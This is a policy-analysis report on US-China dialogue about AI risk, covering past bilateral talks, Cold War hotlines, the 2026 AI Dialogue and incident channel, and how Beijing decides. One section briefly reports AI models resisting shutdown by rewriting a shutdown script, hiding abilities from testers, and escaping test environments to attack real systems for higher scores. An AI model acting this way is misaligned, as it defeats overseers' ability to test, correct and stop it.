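| Case | What the two sides agreed | What strained it | Result |
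|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | No state-backed theft of trade secrets for companies | Weak enforcement, then the trade war | Held in part for about two years, then lapsed |
| Disease surveillance | Joint training and sharing of virus samples | Withheld samples and American staff cuts | Eroded before the pandemic; flu work through the WHO continued |
| Climate, drugs and crime | Regular cooperation between agencies | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Suspended; climate talks resumed after about 3 months, drug talks after about 15 |
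| Maritime safety (MMCA), 1998 | Regular talks on encounters at sea and in the air | Taiwan, and disputes over the agenda | Stopped in 2022; resumed in April 2024 |
| AI talks, May 2024 | Government talks on AI risks | No common agenda and a change of president | Lapsed after one round; a new dialogue began in 2026 |
| Nuclear arms control, November 2023 | Talks between officials | Arms sales to Taiwan | Suspended after one round |

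None of the six continued without interruption, which is evidence against the strong claim that cooperation on shared dangers can be kept separate from quarrels. The record better supports a weaker claim, that routine talks can recover. Talks that had become routine tended to resume, while those held only once either did not resume or did so two years later under another president. That is some comfort for slow dangers such as climate change. It is less useful for AI, because after a gap as long as the MMCA's, officials would return to discuss models that hardly resemble those they had discussed before.

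How much a dispute disrupts talks also depends on its subject. Beijing suspended talks over Taiwan in 2010, 2022 and 2024. Tariffs and chip controls drew many complaints, but in these cases they seldom stopped a meeting about safety. The next large arms sale to Taiwan is probably a greater threat to the AI talks than the next tariff.

The table has only six cases, and they are not independent. One Chinese decision in August 2022 accounts for two rows, and preparations for the Woodside summit helped to start or restart most of the talks in the last four rows. A different president in either country could have changed several results at once. The sample is also biased towards disrupted talks, because reporters cover cancelled meetings and ignore routine ones. The 1979 science and technology agreement, for example, survived the whole period, although the two governments narrowed it when they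 renewed it in December 2024.

Whether an arrangement survives also doesn't show whether it reduced risk. Officials can meet every year and prevent nothing, while a channel that was closed for 20 months may have reduced risk before it closed. None of the six cases includes a war or a disaster on the scale of an engineered pandemic. A common emergency might lead the two governments to cooperate or make them more suspicious of each other, and the one real example, Covid-19, mostly made them more suspicious.

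### How Washington and Moscow kept some channels open

The United States and the Soviet Union had worse relations than Washington and Beijing have now, yet some of their risk-reduction arrangements lasted for decades. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the leaders could take twelve hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to connect their capitals directly by teleprinter. Operators sent each other test messages every hour, including during the Vietnam War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

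American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed each other closely and sometimes pretended to attack, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet warships in two days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, avoid simulated attacks and signal their intentions. Each year the two navies reviewed what had gone wrong.

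Politics could easily have prevented the agreement. Less than three weeks before the signing in Moscow, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main port, which Soviet cargo ships used, but the Soviet leaders signed anyway. In 1985 a Soviet guard shot and killed an American officer in East Germany. The quarrel that followed delayed the yearly review, but the meetings then continued.

Eradicating smallpox required far more practical cooperation. A Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed it in 1958, and the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States paid for much of the work in West Africa, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the World Health Organization's campaign from 1966. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. During the same decade, Soviet military laboratories secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. The campaign eliminated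 a disease that had killed hundreds of millions of people, but it did not create any trust about what each side did with the virus.

These are the famous successes, but Washington and Moscow also broke off many talks. Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put aside a treaty on strategic weapons after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks in November 1983. Arms control tended to suffer when relations worsened. The hotline and the naval agreement did much better, for several reasons.

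The Cuban missile crisis and collisions at sea had already frightened both the United States and the Soviet Union, so neither had to persuade the other that the danger was real. They were also about equally exposed, since a Soviet captain could die in a collision as easily as an American one. Cutting the hotline to punish the other side would therefore have made little sense. Naval officers ran the talks on incidents at sea, and they shared a profession and kept the details out of the newspapers. In the smallpox campaign, an international body directed the work and anyone could count the cases.

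Several of these conditions are missing between Washington and Beijing. The nearest equivalent to the naval scares came in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter hit an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. Afterward, American officials wanted safer encounters, while Chinese officials wanted American planes to stop flying so close to their coast. Beijing can see a rule that makes surveillance safer as help for the people spying on it. The Soviet and American navies had less of this problem because they met on every ocean.

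The two countries' laboratories are not equal in that way either. American companies lead in AI, and the attack on Hugging Face, the clearest scare so far, involved an American company's agents and an American victim. Chinese officials may have found it alarming, but they did not have to deal with the damage. Berlin caused repeated crises until the early 1970s, when a four-power agreement calmed the dispute over access to the city. No comparable agreement has calmed the dispute over Taiwan, which can still end talks between the United States and China.

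Trade gives Washington and Beijing a shared interest that Washington and Moscow mostly lacked. Both governments badly want their economic truce to last, and in 2026 they made their AI talks part of it.

### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

The AI Dialogue began as a vague promise. Just after the May summit in Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping AI models away from non-state actors, as Brookings noted. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to government talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Neither statement specified which ministries would run the talks.

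On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's side in trade talks, met for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York to discuss tariffs, rare earths and AI. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents such as security threats, and that they had "agreed to meet again", according to Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*.

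Four days later, China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the words of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The rest of the ministry's summary covered trade and investment. China's state broadcaster named He and Bessent as the two countries' leads on AI and reported that follow-up would go through the same mechanism.

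On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to establish a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next round in November, although the commerce ministry had already announced the first round. In the White House's version, reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the dialogue would meet by November. Different officials may therefore be counting different meetings. This vagueness matters little while relations are good, but it would matter more if one government later claimed that the other had broken a commitment to meet.

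The stated agendas overlap only in part. Besides the exchange of test methods, Bessent wants the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. The Chinese wording gives equal weight to benefits, which could cover harmless medical projects or a request for better chips. Yuyuan Tantian reported that time was short in September, which is one disadvantage of holding the dialogue on the same day as talks on tariffs and rare earths.

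Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round was set for 27 November. It said the two teams had discussed the agenda and participants several times, in person and online, again under the trade mechanism. On 24 November Caixin still described the round as due that month. It is unclear whether the round took place, and neither government appears to have published an account of it by 3 December.

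That silence is a little surprising, because when Chinese and American officials held their first farm talks under the new Board of Trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the commerce ministry announced them the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI round may have been postponed because of the chip rules, or because staff were busy preparing for Miami. The two sides may also have met without announcing it, since engineers can discuss failures in their own systems more freely without a press release. A readout or a new date would show whether the round took place.

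### Does the trade mechanism protect the talks?

One argument for keeping AI in the trade talks is that He Lifeng and Bessent can reach their presidents directly, whereas the officials who met in Geneva could not easily revive their own talks after one bad meeting. The trade talks also continued through the rare-earth dispute of October 2025, when negotiators still met in Kuala Lumpur, and had reached their eighth round by September 2026. When Beijing suspended talks on drugs and climate in 2022, it spared economic contacts. A Taiwan crisis might therefore do less harm to AI talks under He Lifeng than under the foreign or defence ministry.

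New trade disputes tested the mechanism again in November 2026. Xinhua reported that He Lifeng complained to Bessent about new American trade restrictions in a video call on 6 November, and that both agreed to keep using the mechanism. The chip rental rule followed ten days later. The Trump administration then planned new tariffs of up to 20 per cent on China, the European Union, India and 11 other economies, according to headlines carried with Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. China called the threat a political manoeuvre, but the farm talks went ahead.

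In *How the US and China are pursuing policies that may ultimately undermine*, an opinion column in Mint, Mukherjee thought both governments were deliberately holding back. The new tariffs stayed near the ceiling set in the truce. China extended its suspension of export bans on some critical minerals three days before the suspension was due to end, but kept the licensing system that would let it put pressure on foreign companies at short notice. Both governments know that each could do the other enormous economic damage. The AI talks benefit from this restraint while it lasts.

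The AI talks also share the truce's weaknesses. If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for AI will also be organising retaliation, and they will have little time to work on test methods. A smaller dispute could also harm the talks. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, drawing on the Financial Times, listed ways for Beijing to respond to the chip rules without ending the truce, such as singling out particular American technology companies or requiring more licences for minerals. Postponing an AI meeting would be easier than any of these, because it wouldn't reduce exports and few voters in either country would notice.

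McGuire fears bargaining over export controls, which is harder to prevent when the same two people handle both subjects. Finance and commerce officials are also poorly placed to judge whether a test for dangerous model behaviour works.

But talks held separately from trade also have a poor record. Diplomats and security officials ran both the Geneva round and the nuclear talks, and each met only once. The trade mechanism is therefore probably the safer place for the AI talks for now. It protects them from ordinary friction, and perhaps from some of the anger over Taiwan, but leaves them fully exposed to a breakdown in trade.

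Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a way to reduce that exposure. Representatives appointed by each government would lead a coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups. The subgroups would define types of incident, routinely exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Existing military channels would handle military AI.

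They argue that American and Chinese officials can sustain regular, narrow talks that offer something to both sides, and they use the MMCA as a model. Because the MMCA talks had a 28-month gap, they are better evidence that regular talks restart than that they continue. Restarting is still valuable, because officials who return to an existing agenda do not have to spend their first meeting deciding what to talk about. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case for a "habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis*, a blog post for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

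For talks to become a habit, they need fixed dates. He Lifeng and Bessent could stay in overall charge while a technical group meets every few months, whatever is happening to tariffs. They would have to agree on this while each still wants something from the other, and the truce expires on 10 January 2027.

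## How Beijing decides on technology and crises, and how well outsiders can tell

Any agreement on AI or nuclear risk needs someone in Beijing who can make a promise and get others to keep it. Formally, the Communist Party sets the direction, and ministries write and enforce the rules. But party bodies that publish very little make many of the decisions, so foreigners know far more about how China regulates chatbots than about how it would handle an emergency.

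### From a speech to a rule

The Politburo Standing Committee, seven men led by Xi, has the final say on major decisions. The full Politburo has about two dozen members. Ministries, rather than either of these bodies, draft technical rules. Party commissions, committees of senior leaders with permanent offices, set priorities for the ministries and try to make them cooperate. Unlike these commissions, the Central Military Commission commands the armed forces directly.

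| Party body | Who leads it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff | The internet, data and most AI rules |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier | Research strategy and self-reliance |
| Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission | Xi; He Lifeng runs its office | The economy |
| Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Xi; Wang Yi runs its office | Diplomacy |
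| Central National Security Commission | Xi | Threats at home and abroad |
| Central Military Commission | Xi | Command of the PLA |

Below this level, several agencies share the work on AI, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and has led on the binding AI rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy and promotes the technology's use. The industry ministry supplies technical standards, the science ministry advises on long-term research, the Foreign Ministry handles global governance, and the commerce ministry deals with export controls.

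Recent policy on AI agents shows how an idea moves between them:

1. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Xi called for laws and standards, and for systems of "technological monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", in the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.
2. That September TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. "Preventing loss of control" became part of one of its principles.
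3. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. It told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.
4. Officials have since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

This sequence was less top-down than it looks. In September 2024, seven months before the study session, TC260's first framework described an AI that copies itself and seeks power. Technical experts probably raised the danger first, and Xi's speech then gave regulators a reason to do more about it. If so, foreign engineers who persuade their Chinese counterparts may also influence the leadership, though it could take a year or more.

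Ministries also compete for control of AI policy. The science ministry led the early push for ethics reviews of AI research, but the industry ministry was in charge by the time the final rule came out in 2025. The NDRC gained the most. After ChatGPT's release showed how far behind China was, the leadership made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy without announcing it. Outsiders could see a sign of this from mid-2023, when the NDRC began to appear as the second signatory on major regulations. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group of several ministries, but he could not confirm it.

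### How a crisis would reach Xi

Different people would deal with a military crisis, and they would act much faster. The Central Military Commission answers to Xi rather than to the government. The Ministry of National Defence mainly handles foreign contacts and commands no troops, so an American defence secretary who reaches his Chinese counterpart is talking to a much less powerful official.

After a collision at sea, officers would report through their regional command to the Central Military Commission. Diplomats would send what they had heard from foreigners through the Foreign Ministry, and intelligence officers would report separately. These accounts would probably come together only near the top, in the offices around Xi, where Cai Qi largely controls which papers reach him. Xi could then decide alone or convene the Politburo Standing Committee. Outsiders have inferred this sequence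 from organisation charts and a few old cases, such as the 2001 collision near Hainan, and nobody has seen the current leadership handle a comparable emergency.

This arrangement has two weaknesses in a fast-moving crisis. The officers who made a mistake may write the first report about it, and Xi may have no other account for several hours. A Chinese diplomat who answers an American call may know less than the caller, as American officials suspected during the 2023 balloon episode.

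News of an AI accident would be even harder to get to the right officials. If an agent escaped from a Chinese company, the company would probably tell the CAC or CNCERT, the national body that coordinates responses to cyberattacks. If the agent got into a military network, the PLA would notice first. He Lifeng, who leads the AI Dialogue for China, runs neither the CAC nor the PLA, so he would have to hear from a regulator or a general before he could warn Bessent. Either might hesitate to admit a failure to the trade negotiators. The incident channel therefore needs a rule inside China about who must inform He's team and how quickly.

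### Who came to Geneva and who came to New York

McGuire complained that Washington sent technical experts to the Geneva talks of May 2024 while Beijing sent diplomats. This looks too simple, because Sheehan also lists China's main AI regulator and three other technical or economic agencies in the Chinese delegation. But a diplomat led that delegation, and the list doesn't show who did the talking.

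| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lead | The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania | He Lifeng, vice-premier and Politburo member |
| Other Chinese participants | The science ministry, NDRC, CAC, industry ministry and foreign affairs commission | The main readouts name none |
| American side | The National Security Council, State Department and Commerce Department | Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer |
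| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | Part of two-way trade talks |

Who leads a delegation affects what it can discuss. Diplomats who specialise in North America know the history of the relationship and China's grievances, but they can't say how a regulator would respond if a model hid its abilities during a test. Even within the Foreign Ministry, the arms control department would have been a better choice, since it coordinates the ministry's work on AI. Sheehan thinks putting that department in charge would be an improvement if the ministry leads again.

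He Lifeng outranks those diplomats, and he is a more natural choice for AI than his trade portfolio suggests, because he has ties to the NDRC, the agency that coordinates AI policy. He worked there from 2014 to 2022, first as a vice-chair and then as its head, and a protégé of his runs it now, so he can probably get its help.

The CAC, which has the most experience of testing models, answers to Cai Qi instead. It is also inward-looking, having grown out of the party's control of online speech, and has little practice in discussing technical matters with foreign officials. Sheehan sees the same problem across the system, where officials who are good at talking to Americans often lack power, and powerful officials often lack the experience or inclination to do so. He suggests that the CAC could lead a working group on testing within a delegation led by someone else. If the next list of participants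 includes people from the CAC or TC260, the two sides can compare tests, but if everyone comes from the finance and commerce ministries, they will probably discuss only general principles.

### How the usual evidence misleads

The party can hide even basic facts for a long time. In March 2023 it set up the science and technology commission, which IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, described as a tightening of central control over science. For the next 15 months, foreigners did not know who ran the commission, so a foreign government that wanted to discuss the long-term direction of Chinese science could not have named the person in charge. In June 2024, state media mentioned in a report of a speech that Ding Xuexiang was its head (Zheng, *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, South China Morning Post).

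Outsiders depend heavily on what the party chooses to publish. Plans and targets show what leaders want officials to work towards, but they can be poor forecasts. In December 2020 Xi promised at least 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030, and China passed that figure in 2024. China added 315 gigawatts of solar power alone in 2025, up from 55 in 2021, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University project's discussion of the newest five-year plan. A target for AI could be just as inaccurate, whether too low or too high.

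Speeches come closer to the leaders' own thinking, but the public usually gets an edited summary. After the April 2025 study session, the state news agency published Xi's main points but mentioned the lecture without summarizing it. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is best known for work on self-driving vehicles. That choice weakly suggests that the Politburo was thinking more about AI's practical uses than about losing control of it.

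Repetition can also mislead analysts, because Chinese officials tend to adopt a leader's exact words. For example, Xi's phrase about monitoring, early warning and emergency response reappears almost unchanged in TC260's 2026 framework. Most such repetitions echo a single speech and don't show that another official is worried.

Meeting readouts leave out whatever either side prefers not to publicize. Global Times' *China, US hold economic and trade talks in New York*, the Chinese account of the talks, gave AI a single sentence after a long passage on trade. It did not mention that the Americans had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents. The commerce ministry confirmed the plan for an incident channel eight days later, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

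Draft standards are more useful because engineers have to act on the final versions. The drafts show in unusual detail what regulators are considering, but committees change them, as TC260 did with its mention of chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders can also easily mistake a recommendation for a rule. The tech analyst Poe Zhao pointed out in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that TC260's framework is guidance with no legal force. The binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, so they mostly don't cover a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research, the kind Amodei worries about most.

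Even the rank of the officials Beijing sends to a conference is an ambiguous sign of its priorities. China sent a vice-minister of science to Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and a vice-premier to the Paris AI Summit in 2025, which focused less on safety. The difference could mean that Beijing had lost interest in safety, but it may also partly reflect hurt feelings over the invitations. Sheehan also reports that Chinese leaders believed they were invited late to the British summit, but early and at leader level to the Paris one.

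He gives a similar account of China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Foreign experts had told China that it needed such a body even to be considered for a new international network. Some Chinese specialists who cared about safety also pushed for one, and parts of the bureaucracy then competed to control it. The association is made up of existing organisations, and it is unclear whether it has any power that its members lacked. Its founding is stronger evidence that China wanted to be included than that the leadership feared AI.

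Scholars close to the government can explain such things, and Sheehan's map relies partly on what people in China told him. But these scholars may also present a hope as a plan, or fall behind official thinking. In January 2024, the two Tsinghua scholars whose article CSIS translated thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity sounded a little like science fiction. Within nine months, a committee under the internet regulator described a future AI that competes with people for control.

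### Two meanings of "controllable"

In his April 2025 speech, Xi used the Chinese word *kekong*, or "controllable", in two senses. He asked for "independent, controllable, and collaboratively operating" hardware and software systems, in Geopolitechs' version. There the word means that no foreign government can cut off the supply of Chinese chips or tamper with them. Later he said that AI should stay "safe, reliable, and under effective control", where the word means that people should keep control of AI.

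The difference affects how readers interpret shorter statements. When Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in 2026, some took it as a hint of limits on open models, which assumes the second meaning. Chinese bank regulators had used the same words a decade earlier when they pushed banks towards technology that foreigners did not control. If Xi meant the same thing, he was asking for more Chinese chips, which would do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Translators have to choose one meaning, and people reading the English will rarely notice that the Chinese allows another.

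*Anquan*, which means both safety and security, causes similar trouble. CSIS's translators had to translate it as "safety" once and "security" twice in a single sentence of the Tsinghua article. The "inherent safety risks" listed in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) include both models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that interrupt the supply of chips. An American official who agreed to discuss everything under that heading would therefore be committed to discussing the chip controls.

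### Does the leadership take loss of control seriously?

The best evidence that Beijing takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously is how specific Chinese documents have become. TC260's first framework, in September 2024, said that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An expert commentary on the CAC's website said that a new principle in that version was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The authorities also revised the national emergency plan in February 2025 to name AI among the dangers that officials should watch for.

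TC260's 2026 framework goes further, warning that AI has begun to improve itself and that people might be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. It calls for work on shared principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks" from AI. It also describes models that rewrote the shutdown script instead of shutting down, models that hid their abilities once they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores.

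The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July, about two months before TC260 published the framework. The resemblance somewhat supports Helen Toner's idea that the United States can influence China by showing what it observes. The committee attributed these cases to industry reports, so public disclosure seems to have been enough, without official talks.

All this could be a performance for foreigners, but some of it seems aimed at a Chinese audience. TC260 published the framework with a full English translation on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay and shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The two earlier versions had also appeared in September, so the timing was probably routine. The May policy on agents is harder to explain as publicity, because it contains instructions for Chinese companies. Officials have also kept raising the risks at home. On 1 September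 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape a test environment and attack outside systems, Outlook India reported.

The case against starts with how China ranks its priorities. TC260's 2026 framework gives development and safety equal weight in one clause, then calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" in the next. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027. State media report progress mainly as growth. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) reports that over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers now use AI and that more than 600 million people use generative AI. A government mainly afraid of agents escaping control would be unlikely to set targets for such wide adoption.

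The same article celebrates the open release of Kimi K3, which it calls the world's largest open model, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Yet TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can fix every copy at once. In August, Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Beijing does not appear to have restricted the model's release because of such dangers.

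Chinese companies have also tended to publish little about safety testing. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with almost no safety results and published a detailed evaluation only in September, with the version of its paper in *Nature*. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that testing the company had done before the release. The government has required tests for years, but Sheehan notes that until recently these mainly checked whether a model would produce politically unacceptable content. A company could pass them while knowing little about whether its model would obey a shutdown order.

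Many of these objections also apply to the United States, where companies deploy agents quickly and Trump has rejected calls to slow down. Wide use of a technology is therefore weak evidence that a government thinks it harmless. The government may think the benefits outweigh the danger, or expect to control the danger as it goes along. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

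Senior Chinese officials probably consider loss of control a real danger and believe that standards and state supervision can contain it without slowing development. Some may also think loss of control is most likely to begin in an American laboratory. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. None of this shows what the leadership would give up to reduce the danger. A decision by regulators to hold back a popular Chinese model because it might escape control would be much stronger evidence than another framework.

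### A race for general intelligence, or AI in every factory?

American strategy towards China depends heavily on what Beijing wants from AI. Some think Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work, because whoever builds it first might dominate everyone else. Others think Beijing mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices to raise productivity as the workforce shrinks.

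Supporters of the racing view can point to a 2018 Politburo study session, when Xi said that faster development of AI was important for winning the initiative in global technology competition. United Daily News noted that AI is the only frontier technology to which the Politburo has devoted two such sessions. In January 2026 Xi called AI "epoch-making", and Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) described his remarks as part of a push for global dominance. IGCC also describes an effort to tie China's civilian and military technology more closely, which would make any breakthrough easier to use in weapons.

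The 2025 study session fits the economic view better. The official headline called for "application-driven" development, and Xi listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to use AI, and a huge market. These would help a country spread AI through its economy, but they matter much less for building the most capable model. Liu and Tan (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* that China's path in AI owes less to a wish for global dominance than to domestic aims. They work at Wuhan University, though, and Beijing would like foreigners to share this view.

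China's shortage of chips makes it hard to tell whether its government wants to win a race in AI. A government this short of chips would emphasise practical uses either way. Ding Xuexiang's emphasis on self-reliance, reported in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026), doesn't settle the question either, because China needs its own chips both for practical uses and for a race.

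Open models are also ambiguous evidence of China's aims. Giving away a strong model seems at odds with trying to win a race, but it helps Chinese factories and could make foreign companies depend on Chinese technology. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese industry adapting to the shortage of chips and warns against judging the competition by chips alone. That would be compatible with a third possibility, in which companies such as DeepSeek pursue general intelligence while most of the state cares about wide use.

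Outsiders should learn more from how Beijing allocates its next large supply of good chips than from its speeches. Directing most of them to one or two laboratories for enormous training runs would make the racing view much more convincing, and spreading them among provinces and industries would do the same for the economic view.

The limits Beijing would accept depend partly on whether its leaders mainly want AI to be widely used or are racing to develop it. Leaders who want wide use might accept a cap on the largest training runs fairly easily but resist limits on open models, while leaders who are racing would resist the cap most. American negotiators could get some evidence of Beijing's priorities by proposing both limits and seeing which one the Chinese delegation resists more.

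### Why China has become harder to read

Foreigners have lost several of the sources that might settle such questions. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China counted at least 18 expulsions of foreign journalists in the first half of 2020, many from the American newspapers that did the most investigative work. The United States and China eased some visa rules for journalists in late 2021. Reporting from outside the country is a poor substitute, because a reporter in Taipei or Seoul can read a regulation but can't easily meet the official who drafted it.

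Documents also became harder to get. Starting in April 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off foreign subscribers' access to some collections, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks. Other providers restricted company records. In May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Beijing had acted partly because American research institutes were using such data to study sensitive subjects, including the PLA's purchases of AI. If that is right, publishing good research on China can help prompt Beijing to restrict the sources it relied on. This gives researchers a reason not to disclose some of their methods, which makes their conclusions harder for others to check.

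Fewer Americans can read the Chinese-language sources that remain available. Enrolments in Chinese at American colleges fell from about 61,000 in 2013 to about 46,000 in 2021, according to the Modern Language Association. Far fewer Americans now study in China, so fewer of those students will learn how officials talk outside speeches.

The military purges also made it harder for outsiders to know who commands Chinese forces and whom to call. Six generals joined Xi on the Central Military Commission in October 2022. By the end of January 2026, the party had expelled three of them and put two more under investigation, leaving Xi and Zhang Shengmin as the only active members. One of the two under investigation was Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer. Jake Sullivan had met him in Beijing in August 2024, a rare conversation between a White House official and someone so close to the top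 of the Chinese command.

Foreign analysts have attributed Zhang's fall to corruption, a dispute over Xi's authority, or both, but they have little hard evidence to settle the question. The cause matters in a crisis because removing generals for taking bribes may leave a more professional army, while removing them for disagreeing with Xi will make their successors less willing to tell him that an apparent attack might be a false alarm.

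### What translators and safety researchers have added

Published Chinese policy is easier to follow now than in 2015. DigiChina and CSIS translate Chinese documents and articles on technology, and CSIS prints the Chinese beside the English so readers can check the translation. Newsletters such as Geopolitechs often explain a new rule within days. These projects partly replace World News Connection, which sold the US government's translations of foreign media to the public until the end of 2013.

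But translators choose what to translate, and their choices can give quite different impressions. David Cowhig, who runs a translation blog, calls talk of an AI doomsday a distraction in Cowhig (2026), *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy*. He lists texts there including one on keeping AI training data ideologically pure and one on how China's state security officials see AI. His blog and AI safety groups both draw on real documents, but a reader who relied on his blog would think mostly of censorship and spying, while one who followed only the safety groups would think of a government preparing for runaway AI.

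Concordia AI, based in Beijing and Singapore, has done the most to document AI safety in China. Since October 2023 it has published reports that collect regulations, research papers and expert statements, much of which had not been available in English. Siddiqui and colleagues used the first report as one of two sources of government documents when comparing the United States and China. Concordia's staff can also talk to Chinese developers and officials, which few foreign researchers can now do regularly.

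That access may make the group less candid, since anyone working in Beijing has reasons to be tactful about the government. Its reports also select texts that concern safety, so they can show what China's safety policy contains but are less useful for judging how much that policy matters when safety conflicts with growth. To judge that, outsiders would need to learn who won the argument in an actual conflict between the two, and those are the cases the party is least likely to publish.

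## Would a warning channel be used in an emergency?

In an emergency, American or Chinese officials might need a reliable answer from the other government within hours. Trump and Xi agreed to create the incident channel for such moments. But neither government has published rules for it, and Chinese leaders and officers have refused or ignored American calls in several past crises.

### What the two governments agreed

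Each government published a single sentence about the channel. The White House wrote that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used nearly the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also wrote that the two countries had already "established" the AI Dialogue, but both governments described the channel as something they still had to set up.

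The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date. Almost two months later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reported that the details should be settled in the following days. Neither government seems to have announced any details since.

The biggest gap is the lack of a clear definition of "incident". EconoTimes reported that Bessent has talked about prompt warnings of serious incidents involving a country's own models, but neither published sentence contains those limits. Caixin described the channel in Chinese as one for "AI-related incidents", a slightly wider phrase that could include spies stealing a model. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and "who sits at each end". The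 two governments have not said publicly who will answer, how fast, or what information they will share. The negotiators evidently know about most of these gaps, since the November agenda that Yuyuan Tantian described included reporting times and the content of warnings.

The channel was probably easy to agree on because it doesn't limit either country's technology. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Berkowitz reported that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The comparison is premature, because the line to Moscow had equipment, trained operators and hourly tests. The two presidents also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according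 to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

### When Beijing has answered and when it has not

The two presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington said the bombing was a mistake. Bill Clinton tried to phone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week.

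After the collision near Hainan in April 2001, American officers called their Chinese counterparts and got no answer. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited about twelve hours for a meeting with a senior Chinese diplomat. The delay did not make the crisis much worse, since the American plane had already landed at a Chinese base, but twelve hours would be a very long time during a cyberattack.

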